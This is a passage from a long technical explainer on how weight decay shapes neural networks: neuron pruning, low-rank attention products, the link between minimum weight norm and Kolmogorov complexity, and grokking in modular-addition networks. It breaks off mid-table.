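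Consider a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4), whose L2 norm is 5, and a single outgoing weight of 0.2. Half the sum of the squared weights is 12.52. After the rescaling, the incoming weights are (0.6, 0.8), the outgoing weight is 1, and the cost is 1. In general, if **a** is the vector of incoming weights and **b** the vector of outgoing weights, the cheapest scaling makes their norms equal and costs

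‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖

Each neuron's penalty uses norms that are not squared, so the sum of these penalties across a layer works like an L1 penalty with one term per neuron. Statisticians call this a group lasso. If a neuron reduces the loss too little to offset its penalty, weight decay shrinks all its weights to zero together, effectively removing the neuron.

The weights inside a surviving neuron can still be dense. Because ‖**a**‖ is an L2 norm, the penalty depends on the length of **a**, regardless of whether the neuron responds to one input or a mixture of all of them. Decay can therefore leave fewer neurons to study, each still with hundreds of nonzero weights.

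Decay does not reliably merge duplicate neurons either. If a neuron with incoming and outgoing norms of 1 splits into two copies, each with both norms equal to 1/√2, each copy contributes half of the original output and half of the original L2 penalty. The total penalty is unchanged, so decay does not favor one neuron over two copies of it. Hinton noted a stronger effect in 1986, where sharing a function between two units lowered the penalty.

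*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) shows that strong weight decay can even make different neurons alike. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, changes neither the loss nor the L2 norm. If the neurons differ, replacing both with their average lowers the norm. This may raise the loss, but with strong enough decay, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the increase. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, neurons in the next-to-last layer formed blocks with strongly correlated activities. Such blocks were rare without weight decay.

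A different penalty can rule out surplus neurons. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) combines each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in a penalty with an exponent p below 1. For small enough p, minimizing this penalty gives a network that fits the data with the fewest possible neurons. The proof doesn't give an efficient way to calculate how small p must be. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove groups of weights, such as image filters or attention heads, while keeping ordinary L2 decay. The method multiplies each group by one or more extra trainable numbers. Decay on the group and these numbers then adds up to a penalty that can remove the whole group.

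### The parity task

A small experiment at Google shows why the choice of penalty matters when people inspect trained weights. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,200 random strings of 30 binary digits. The network had to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. The other 27 digits were irrelevant to the answer, but a network could use them to memorise the training strings.

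The network memorised first, when its weights were dense and many of those connected to the distracting digits were large. Most of these weights then shrank smoothly, but test accuracy jumped suddenly when the last of them were close to zero. The training loss rose slightly just before this jump, as the smaller weights fit the training data slightly less well. At the end, a drawing of the weights showed that only the first three digits mattered.

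The experiment is a clear example of decay making weights readable, but a footnote in the article says the decay was an L1 penalty. With the more common L2 penalty, the network had many small weights and redundant neurons. This can happen because, as the calculation for duplicate neurons shows, two half-strength copies have the same L2 penalty as one neuron. An L1 penalty applied directly to the weights is smaller for the single neuron. For example, if the single neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The two copies have four weights of 1/√2, so their penalty is 4/√2, or about 2.83.

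Pearce and colleagues also trained more than a thousand networks on this task, nine for each combination of settings. With too little decay, the networks never stopped memorising, and with too much they learned nothing. Between these extremes, stronger decay made them generalise without a separate memorising phase. In their modular addition network, decay led to generalisation only if at least one weight matrix was itself a product of two matrices.

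### Products of matrices

The singular values of a matrix are the counterpart of the size of a single weight. A matrix rotates its input, stretches it along perpendicular directions, and rotates the result, and the singular values are the amounts of stretching. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, so L2 decay on a single matrix shrinks all the singular values without making any of them zero, just as it does with single weights.

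Now let W = AB, with decay on A and B. Write W as USVᵀ, where U and V contain the perpendicular directions and S holds the singular values σ on its diagonal. Taking A = U√S and B = √SVᵀ gives the right product, and the squared entries of each factor add up to Σσ. The penalty is then

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = Σσ

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. No other pair with the same product has a lower penalty. The sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, is an L1 norm for the directions of a matrix, and it can reduce small singular values to zero.

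Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out a simple case. A linear network learns a target matrix with squared error from inputs that vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. If the network is a single matrix, decay turns each target singular value s into s/(1 + λ). If it is a product of two large enough matrices, training settles at s − λ, or at zero when s is below λ. Their formulas give the following values for λ = 0.5:

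| Singular value of the target | Learned by a single matrix | Learned by a product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |

The single matrix keeps rank 5, while the product drops to rank 3. But a low-rank matrix need not be sparse, as in the symmetry-detecting network of 1986.

Longer chains of matrices can lose even more directions. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that every weight matrix below the last layer has rank 1 at any stationary point of training with weight decay in the deep linear networks it analyses. Other networks become low-rank on average. The result holds regardless of how well the network performs, so low rank alone is not evidence of a good solution.

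### Low-rank attention layers

Every attention layer in a transformer contains products of matrices. To determine how much one position in a text should draw on another, each attention head multiplies the first position's vector by a query matrix and the second's by a key matrix, then compares the results. The two matrices affect this comparison only through their product. The information that the head passes on goes through the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix.

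Kobayashi and colleagues proved that at any local minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty on two such factors, the product of the factors is a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. They also proved that under gradient flow, the difference between the two penalised losses shrinks to zero exponentially fast if the factors stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before training converges, which matters for language models because their training usually stops before reaching a minimum. For AdamW, the analysis of where training settles needs simplifying assumptions, so the case that it favours low rank relies more on experiments.

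Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. They used AdamW to train an image model, a language model with 125 million parameters, and a two-layer transformer that had to recall pairs of symbols. In each case, stronger decay on the attention layers lowered the rank of both products. The common setting λ = 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay.

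They also examined the published weights of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. If decay has balanced the factors, corresponding rows of the query and key matrices should have equal norms. The norms were mostly equal, and the L2 penalty on the factors almost equalled the nuclear norm of the product. This fits the theory, but it shows that the factors are balanced, not that their product has low rank. There is also no copy of Llama 2 trained without decay for comparison, and matrices that start with similar row norms might keep them for other reasons.

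Low rank did not clearly improve the language model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lowest with a decay of 0.1 on the attention layers and rose slightly at 0.25. With the strongest decay on the other layers, for example, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the loss of rank as a possibly unintended side effect and suggest setting decay separately for attention layers.

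### Rank in newer language models

Later experiments with larger models found a weaker effect at the usual decay strength. Han and colleagues measured rank in a language model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With λ = 0.1, both attention products had nearly the highest rank their dimensions allow. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to its maximum rank. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product hardly changed up to λ = 1.0. Above that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

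In theory, weight decay need not produce low rank. A nuclear-norm penalty removes a direction only if the loss would push it away from zero with a force weaker than λ, and in a model that uses most of its directions, few may meet this condition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) adds that the nuclear norm describes only the factorisation of each product with the smallest L2 penalty. Considering all factorisations, under a Gaussian prior on the key and query weights, gives a penalty that resembles the nuclear norm for large singular values but an ordinary L2 penalty for small ones. On this account, the pressure to remove a direction fades as the direction weakens.

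Stronger decay helped Han and colleagues' models learn new tasks later. Of the values tested, λ = 1.0 gave models trained on 20 tokens per parameter the best results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that lower attention rank may contribute by keeping out noise from the original training text. Decay also changed other properties of the models, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of rank.

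Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, applied a nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix. Ordinary decay multiplies all singular values by the same number, so a decay step on its own doesn't change their proportions. Spectral weight decay subtracts approximately the same amount from each, which shrinks the small ones proportionally more. In a language model with 257 million parameters, it lowered the average effective rank, a measure of how evenly the singular values are distributed, by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%.

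They then replaced the weight matrices of a 500-million-parameter model with products of smaller matrices, allowing the validation loss to rise by up to 4%. This shrank the model by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay, but only 1.14 after standard decay, which had evidently left most matrices with many directions that mattered. Applying spectral decay only in a short final stage of training, after ordinary pretraining, raised the loss much more for the same reduction in rank.

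### Why decay does not line features up with neurons

Even when decay reduces the number of directions, it does not by itself align them with individual units, because rotating a vector does not change its L2 norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The L2 norm is still 1, but the L1 norm rises from 1 to about 1.41. An L1 penalty is therefore lower when a feature is stored in one unit than when it is shared between two, while an L2 penalty is the same in both cases.

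In a product AB, this leaves the units between the two matrices without a fixed meaning. For any rotation R,

(AR)(RᵀB) = AB

and the rotated factors have the same L2 norms as the original ones. Suppose that two units between A and B each carry one feature. Turning their axes by 45 degrees makes each unit carry an equal mixture of both, yet the output and the penalty stay the same. Kobayashi and colleagues' formula for balanced factors contains exactly such an arbitrary rotation. Decay can reduce five hidden directions to three, but a person who inspects the units one at a time may still find a mixture of all three in each.

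Something other than L2 decay must therefore make particular axes special. A ReLU does so because it acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes before it generally changes the output. Decay can therefore remove individual neurons in a ReLU layer, but only directions in a purely linear layer. Adam also rescales each weight's gradient separately, so training with it can depend on the choice of axes even when the loss and the penalty do not.

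The freedom to rotate the axes, called rotation symmetry, also helps cause low rank. Ziyin trained a product of matrices to reproduce a 200-dimensional target and found that noisy gradients, like weight decay, pushed the product towards low rank. Adding a connection that bypassed the matrices broke the symmetry, and the solution stayed at full rank.

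## Does a small weight norm mean a simple function?

Krogh and Hertz argued that the smallest weights that fit the data are, in a loose sense, the least complex solution. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves an exact version of this for one class of networks, using a standard definition of complexity from computer science.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Similarly, the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute K in general.

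Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The constant hardly matters for very complex functions, but it can decide which of two small functions counts as simpler. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more broadly that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so every predictor favours simplicity by some measure.

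### The theorem for looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it produces a halting signal, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. In Musat's version, each pass adds one position of memory, so the network can run any computer program. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed step δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum.

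For any finite p ≥ 1, let S be the sum of |w|^p over all weights, divided by δ^p. With p = 2, this is the sum of squared weights in units of δ². The theorem concerns the smallest S among all networks that compute f:

S ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The right side is about 50,000 for a function with a complexity of one million bits, and about 96,000 for one with a complexity of two million bits.

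### Why the norm counts nonzero weights

With real-valued weights, spreading a fixed total over ever more weights keeps lowering the L2 penalty. Constant precision sets a limit to this, because no nonzero weight can be smaller than δ. Each nonzero weight therefore adds at least 1 to S, and exactly 1 if its size is δ. For δ = 0.25:

| Weights | Nonzero weights | S with p = 1 | S with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
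| (0.25, −0.25, 0, 0.25) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 16 |

S is never smaller than the number of nonzero weights, and the two are equal when every nonzero weight is δ or −δ. Musat's proof stores a program almost entirely in weights of this size, which is why the theorem has the same form for L1 and L2. The theorem does not extend to the L-infinity norm, which is 0.25 whether a network has one weight of that size or a million.

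The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. A weight with a fixed number of possible values can store only a fixed number of bits in its value, but its position among N possible places stores log₂ N bits, a number that grows with the size of the network.

### From weights to a program

The first half of the proof turns any network into a program. Suppose the network has N nonzero weights. Units without a nonzero incoming weight do nothing, so Musat deletes them. At most about N units remain, so every weight matrix has at most about N rows and columns.

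The program consists of a fixed simulator for looped transformers and a list of the nonzero weights. For each matrix, the list contains the number of nonzero weights in each row, followed by each weight's column and value. Each column index takes log₂ N bits, and the row counts and values together take a constant times S bits. Storing a row index for every weight as well would roughly double the number of bits needed to record the weights' positions.

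Since N is at most S, the program has at most S log₂ S bits plus a constant times S. The shortest program for f is no longer than this one, so S cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f). A network with S = 1,000 can be described in about 10,000 bits plus the term proportional to S.

This description also implies that if a network fits all its training examples and halts on every input, then with high probability its error rate on new data is below roughly S log₂ S divided by the number of training examples, plus smaller terms. The bound does not depend on the number of zero weights, but it is loose. With S = 1,000, it is uninformative until there are more than 10,000 examples.

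### From a program to weights

The second half stores a program of n bits in a square matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. Only the positions of the nonzero entries carry information. A 4 × 4 matrix with three nonzero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 512 nine-bit strings its own pattern, so three nonzero weights can store nine bits. A 100 × 100 matrix with 100 nonzero entries can store about 803 bits, or about eight per nonzero weight.

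The network then has to read its own matrix. Two sets of units act as counters, one for the current row and one for the current column. The column counter selects a column of the matrix, whose entries are all 0 or δ. The circuit subtracts δ from every entry and adds it back only in the current row. A ReLU then sets every entry outside that row to zero, leaving only the selected entry. Each pass through the loop reads one entry and advances the counters.

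The network writes the recovered bits into its memory, and a fixed set of weights decodes them and runs the program. These weights are the same for every program, so they add only a constant to the weight norm. Musat chooses a matrix with about n/(log₂ n)² rows, which makes the counters' contribution to the norm negligible in the limit. This leaves about n/log₂ n nonzero entries, which matches the lower bound.

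### Circuits and logical formulas

Results for networks without loops use other measures of simplicity. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its result to its input, and measures simplicity by circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function within an error ε. Circuit size differs from program length when a computation repeats, because a short program can run a loop a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition.

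Jacot's argument starts from random pruning. For each weight, let a be its absolute value multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it, and let R be the sum of these numbers. Pruning keeps each weight with a probability that increases with a, and rescales the remaining weights so that the average stays the same. To a first approximation, this can reduce the network to R²/ε² nonzero weights with an error of ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 10,000 weights are enough, however large the original network was. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of R.

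A small R therefore implies a small circuit. Jacot also proves a partial converse, but converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R might produce a million gates where a thousand would be enough. R is also a weighted L1 norm, whereas weight decay reduces the L2 norm. The result gives a reason to expect some penalties to produce simple functions, but it does not show that ordinary weight decay minimises circuit size.

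Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, found a more literal match between a network's weights and a description of its function. Their two-layer networks take binary inputs and have first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents a list of conditions on the inputs. A weight of 1 means the input must be 1, a weight of −1 means it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means it can be either. For example, a unit with weights (1, 0, −1) and a bias of 0 outputs 1 only when the first input is 1 and the third is 0. The second layer checks whether any hidden unit is on.

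Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of several ANDs. Every nonzero weight has size 1, so the sum of squared first-layer weights equals the number of conditions in the formula, and the smallest norm gives the shortest formula.

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes experiments on networks with seven binary inputs. The weights were discrete, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult, so the experiments used a random search that favoured low loss and, with weight decay, a low norm. One task was to tell whether the first four inputs contained an odd number of ones. Without decay, the search found a sparse network with 89% test accuracy. With decay, it found the shortest formula exactly, using eight hidden units with four conditions each, and reached 100%.

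Decay did not help with the parity of six or seven inputs. The shortest DNF formula for seven inputs has 64 ANDs with seven conditions each, or 448 nonzero weights. A program for the same function is much simpler, because it only needs to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Whether a preference for small norms favours parity therefore depends on how small a norm the architecture needs to represent it.

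### How far the theorem reaches

Musat's theorem holds in the limit, and the construction in its proof converges slowly. With the matrix size used in the proof, a program of one million bits needs about 375,000 nonzero entries, whereas K/log₂ K is about 50,000. At a trillion bits, the number is still about twice the limiting value. The counters add to the excess because their weights have size 1. With δ = 0.1 and p = 2, each of these weights counts as 100 units, so for the million-bit program the reading circuit contributes about 2.3 million units, six times as much as the stored program. A more efficient construction could reduce these numbers, but the theorem does not give a size at which the approximation becomes accurate.

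The theorem also concerns the global minimum over all weights and network sizes, whereas training drifts towards smaller norms from wherever it first fits the data. No training method can find this minimum in every case, because an algorithm that always found the smallest looped network could be used to compute K to within a small percentage for complex functions, which is impossible.

Musat connects the theorem to the penalised loss. At the loss's global minimum, the total length of the program and the data encoded with its help exceeds the shortest possible total by only a small fraction. This requires a penalty strength matched to the logarithm of the shortest total length. That length is not known in advance, but a rough estimate is enough.

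Precision also limits the norm as a measure of simplicity. Floating-point weights can be extremely close to zero without reaching it, so the norm no longer works as a count of nonzero weights. It also doesn't measure how many digits a weight needs. Replacing a weight of 0.5 with 0.4837 lowers the L2 penalty, but the new number takes more digits to write.

Experiments on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, show that norm penalties can favour the wrong solution. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found that for one simple language the correct network was not an optimum of the loss with an L1 or L2 penalty. It was an optimum when they minimised the number of bits needed to describe the network and the data together. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length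 Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from perfect solutions and found that training moved the networks away from them with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. Because this also happened without a penalty, decay cannot be the only cause, but it can contribute because it still shrinks the weights where the loss gradient is zero.

Even if the network with the smallest norm is simple, typical networks with small norms may not be. This matters if the penalty is interpreted as a Bayesian prior over weights. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, the few nonzero weights almost never form a path from input to output, so nearly all the networks produce nothing. Musat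 therefore doubts that common distributions over weights favour short programs in the way the minimum norm does, but leaves the case of unlimited growth partly open.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that networks without loops, when given random weights, compute simple functions of binary inputs far more often than complex ones. The strength of this bias toward simple functions depended on the spread of the weights. When the standard deviation was 8 instead of 1, each simple function was still more likely than each complex one, but there are so many more complex functions that the networks mostly computed those. The networks had not been trained, so weight decay did not cause the bias.

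### Why a short program can be hard to read

Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a program is, not how hard it is to understand. Programmers make code readable with descriptive names, comments and repeated patterns, all of which add length. A very long lookup table can be easier to follow than a very short program that depends on an obscure trick.

The four-input parity network is readable in the sense that each of its eight hidden units has a plain description, such as "the first input is 1 and the next three are 0". But a person still has to notice that the eight descriptions together mean "an odd number of ones", because that shorter explanation does not appear in any single weight or unit.

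The matrix in Musat's proof is much harder to read, although it is sparse and its entries take only two values. For example, three nonzero weights can be placed in a 4 × 4 matrix in 560 ways, which is enough to store nine bits if each pattern is numbered and the number is written in binary. None of the three weights then stands for a particular bit, and moving one of them can change several bits. Describing what each weight does on its own would reveal almost nothing about the program.

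This difficulty extends beyond that code. If a network is close to the minimum norm for a very complex function, the list of its nonzero positions is already almost as short as the shortest program for that function. Any regularity that made the list much shorter would also give a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The pattern as a whole must therefore look nearly random, without the repetition that usually helps people find structure. Trained networks may stay far from this minimum, and the redundancy they keep could make them easier to interpret.

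## What did weight decay do in the small networks that have been reverse-engineered?

Several research groups have worked out weight by weight how small networks add two numbers modulo a fixed number. Networks trained with weight decay usually switched from memorising examples to using a compact trigonometric algorithm. Researchers still disagree about whether weight decay produces this algorithm or mainly removes the weights that obscure it.

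### Adding numbers on a circle

One way to add modulo 12, where 7 + 8 is 3, is to add angles. Each hour on a clock spans 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer had learned a version of this method for addition modulo 113. The network first turns each input number a into a vector, its embedding, which contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle w equals 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.

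The middle layers then combine the two inputs a and b using the addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer computes a score for every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network computes a score like this for each of several frequencies and adds them up. The total for each answer is its logit, which the network converts into a probability.

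One frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
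| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.591 |

The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16, and the right answer leads them by about 2.4. A single frequency with five times the strength would give a lead of only 0.008. To match the lead of 2.4, it would need logits about 300 times larger, and therefore much larger weights. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason networks trained with weight decay use several frequencies, although a solution with one frequency would be simpler to write down.

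### Reading the weights as waves

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, and each step used all the training examples. Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no gradient would halve about every 690 steps.

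The raw weights form waves rather than isolated nonzero entries, so Nanda and colleagues read them with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. In this form, the embedding matrix was sparse. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later layers made significant use of five.

The matrix from the ReLU units to the logits had a rank of approximately 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The part outside these ten directions was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Most individual units were also interpretable. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the unit's activity.

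To check that the network relied on these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks with different starting weights learned the same algorithm, each using its own three or four frequencies.

Decay may also have made one part of the network harder to understand. Two of the four attention heads mainly amplified the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect that decay kept the embeddings small and that the network compensated by enlarging them in the attention layer. This would fit the earlier calculation that, for a fixed product, the L2 penalty is lowest when the factors are equal in size.

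### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it earlier in training, using two quantities. The *restricted loss* is the loss computed with only the five key frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The *excluded loss* is the training loss computed without those frequencies in the logits. It stays low as long as the network only memorises, because memorisation does not depend on those frequencies.

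During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its training examples. The excluded loss fell along with the training loss, and the test loss stayed high.

From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. The network was gradually replacing memorisation with the trigonometric circuit. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly over the same period, which Nanda and colleagues interpret as evidence that weight decay was driving the change.

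The test loss dropped suddenly only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the embeddings became much sparser in frequency. By then the circuit already worked, and decay was removing the remains of memorisation, which had still been interfering with the answers on new pairs. This cleanup's length is plausible, since 4,600 steps of decay shrink a weight that receives no gradient to 1% of its size.

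### Training with less decay or another penalty

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks without weight decay. In the run they show, the network never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise either, so there was no sign of the circuit. Weaker decay (λ = 0.3) delayed generalisation, and stronger decay (λ = 3) brought it forward. The appendix gives about 3,000 steps for λ = 0.3 and 20,000 for λ = 3, but these numbers contradict its own description, so they are probably swapped.

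The amount of data also mattered. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorise, networks did not generalise with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. For addition modulo 401, they generalised immediately at every strength tested, from 0.3 to 8. Networks trained modulo 113 on at least 60% of the pairs also skipped the memorising phase but learned the same algorithm, so a readable solution does not require a long delay before generalising.

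An L1 penalty never led to generalisation in these experiments. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because it favours few active units, whereas the trigonometric algorithm needs waves spread over many units. But they tried only three penalty strengths, and Notsawo and colleagues later trained a network with an L1 penalty that did generalise on addition modulo 97, so the failure may be due to the settings. On the parity task, by contrast, an L1 penalty gave the cleaner weights because the solution used only a few inputs.

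### Why decay favours the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch by how much weight each solution needs. Cross-entropy still rewards larger logits after the network gets every training example right, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. If a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both give the right answers, training should come to rely on the more efficient one, which produces larger logits with the same weight norm.

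A simplified model makes this concrete. Let the generalising circuit contribute g to the correct logit and the memorising circuit m. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. The norm needed to produce g therefore grows as g^(1/κ). If the circuits share no weights, the squared norm of the whole network is

P_G² g^(2/κ) + P_M² m^(2/κ)

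where P_G and P_M are the norms that each circuit needs for a logit of 1.

In one of their simulations, Varma and colleagues set P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. The smallest squared norm that produces a total logit of 9 is 36, with g = 8 from the generalising circuit and m = 1 from the memorising circuit. The generalising circuit alone would need a squared norm of about 39, and the memorising circuit alone about 156. Decay therefore leaves some memorisation. When κ is 2 or more, the smallest-norm solution uses only the generalising circuit, for the same reason that decay on products of weights can produce exact zeros.

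The simulation reproduced the delay only when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the two circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss, and it never fell if the generalising circuit was the less efficient of the two.

Varma and colleagues expected memorisation to become less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example takes more weight to memorise. A general rule should need no extra weight, because it already covers the new examples. To test this, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the trigonometric circuit accounted for over 95% of the logits' size. To produce the same logit, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when trained on more examples, but generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between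 runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

### When decay undoes generalisation

If memorisation is more efficient than the general rule for small datasets and less efficient for large ones, the two solutions must be equally efficient at some size in between. Below this critical size, weight decay should favour memorisation, even in a network that has already learned the general rule.

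Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 pairs modulo 113 until the networks answered every pair correctly. They then continued training on only a subset of those pairs. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, although the network had seen no new or conflicting examples. They call this *ungrokking*. The subset size at which it happened was almost the same for different strengths of decay, as they had predicted, and most of the other tasks they tried gave the same result.

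Decay can therefore weaken a readable circuit as well as strengthen one. In networks trained on subsets of different sizes, the contribution of the trigonometric circuit relative to memorisation changed smoothly with subset size, over six orders of magnitude.

Near the critical size, the theory allows a stable mixture of the two solutions. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each. At least six ended with middling test accuracy after a long delay, and many others stayed at a similar level for millions of steps before generalising fully.

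However, the critical size is not a single number. Networks trained from scratch reached 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned the rule reached the same accuracy when then trained on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. In the runs modulo 53, networks generalised with λ = 5 but not with λ = 1, which is also hard to reconcile with a critical size that does not depend on weight decay. Longer training with λ = 1 might have removed the difference.

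Varma and colleagues consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because networks sometimes generalise late without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself may similarly push networks towards efficient circuits.

### A network with 24 neurons

Pearce and colleagues found a similar algorithm in an even smaller network for addition modulo 67. The network has 3,216 weights and one hidden layer of 24 ReLU units. As it began to generalise, its noisy weights became periodic. Each unit's final weights rise and fall several times as the input goes from 0 to 66. A Fourier transform showed that the network ended up using the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

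To understand how such a network multiplies cosines without attention, Pearce and colleagues built a version with the circle already in place. Five hidden units and 20 trained weights were enough to solve the task. In the trained solution, the units' input weights point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and their output weights go round the circle twice as fast. If the units square their input instead of applying a ReLU, the score for answer c is, up to a constant factor,

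cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the same score as in the transformer. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, and it is close to zero when they are on opposite sides. For a = 33 and b = 0 at frequency 1, it is about 0.0005. Other frequencies place the same two numbers elsewhere on the circle, which is another reason to use several frequencies.

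Decay made this network generalise only if at least one weight matrix was the product of two matrices. Pearce and colleagues observed that the solution that generalises is sparse in terms of frequencies, but that its multiplied-out matrices have large norms. An L2 penalty on those matrices therefore did not favour that solution.

Factoring may have helped because decay then acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, which favours matrices with few directions. Each frequency needs only a cosine and a sine direction, so a solution with four frequencies needs about eight. Pearce and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that factoring a particular matrix could help in some settings and hurt in others.

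### How decay changes the gradients

Decay can also affect a layer indirectly, by limiting what the other layers do. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied this in a network for addition modulo 17. Its embeddings have two dimensions, so each number is a point in a plane. The network adds the points for its two inputs, and the later layers have to compute the answer from the position of the sum.

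The points usually formed a grid or a circle. Muşat trained 100 networks at each of four decay strengths and counted how many formed circles. For the others, Muşat counted the flaws in the grid, meaning pairs of numbers whose sum lies closest to a sum with a different answer. The accuracies below are averages over all 100 networks, calculated from the separate results for circles and grids:

| Weight decay | Circles | Average flaws in the other networks | Average accuracy on unseen pairs |
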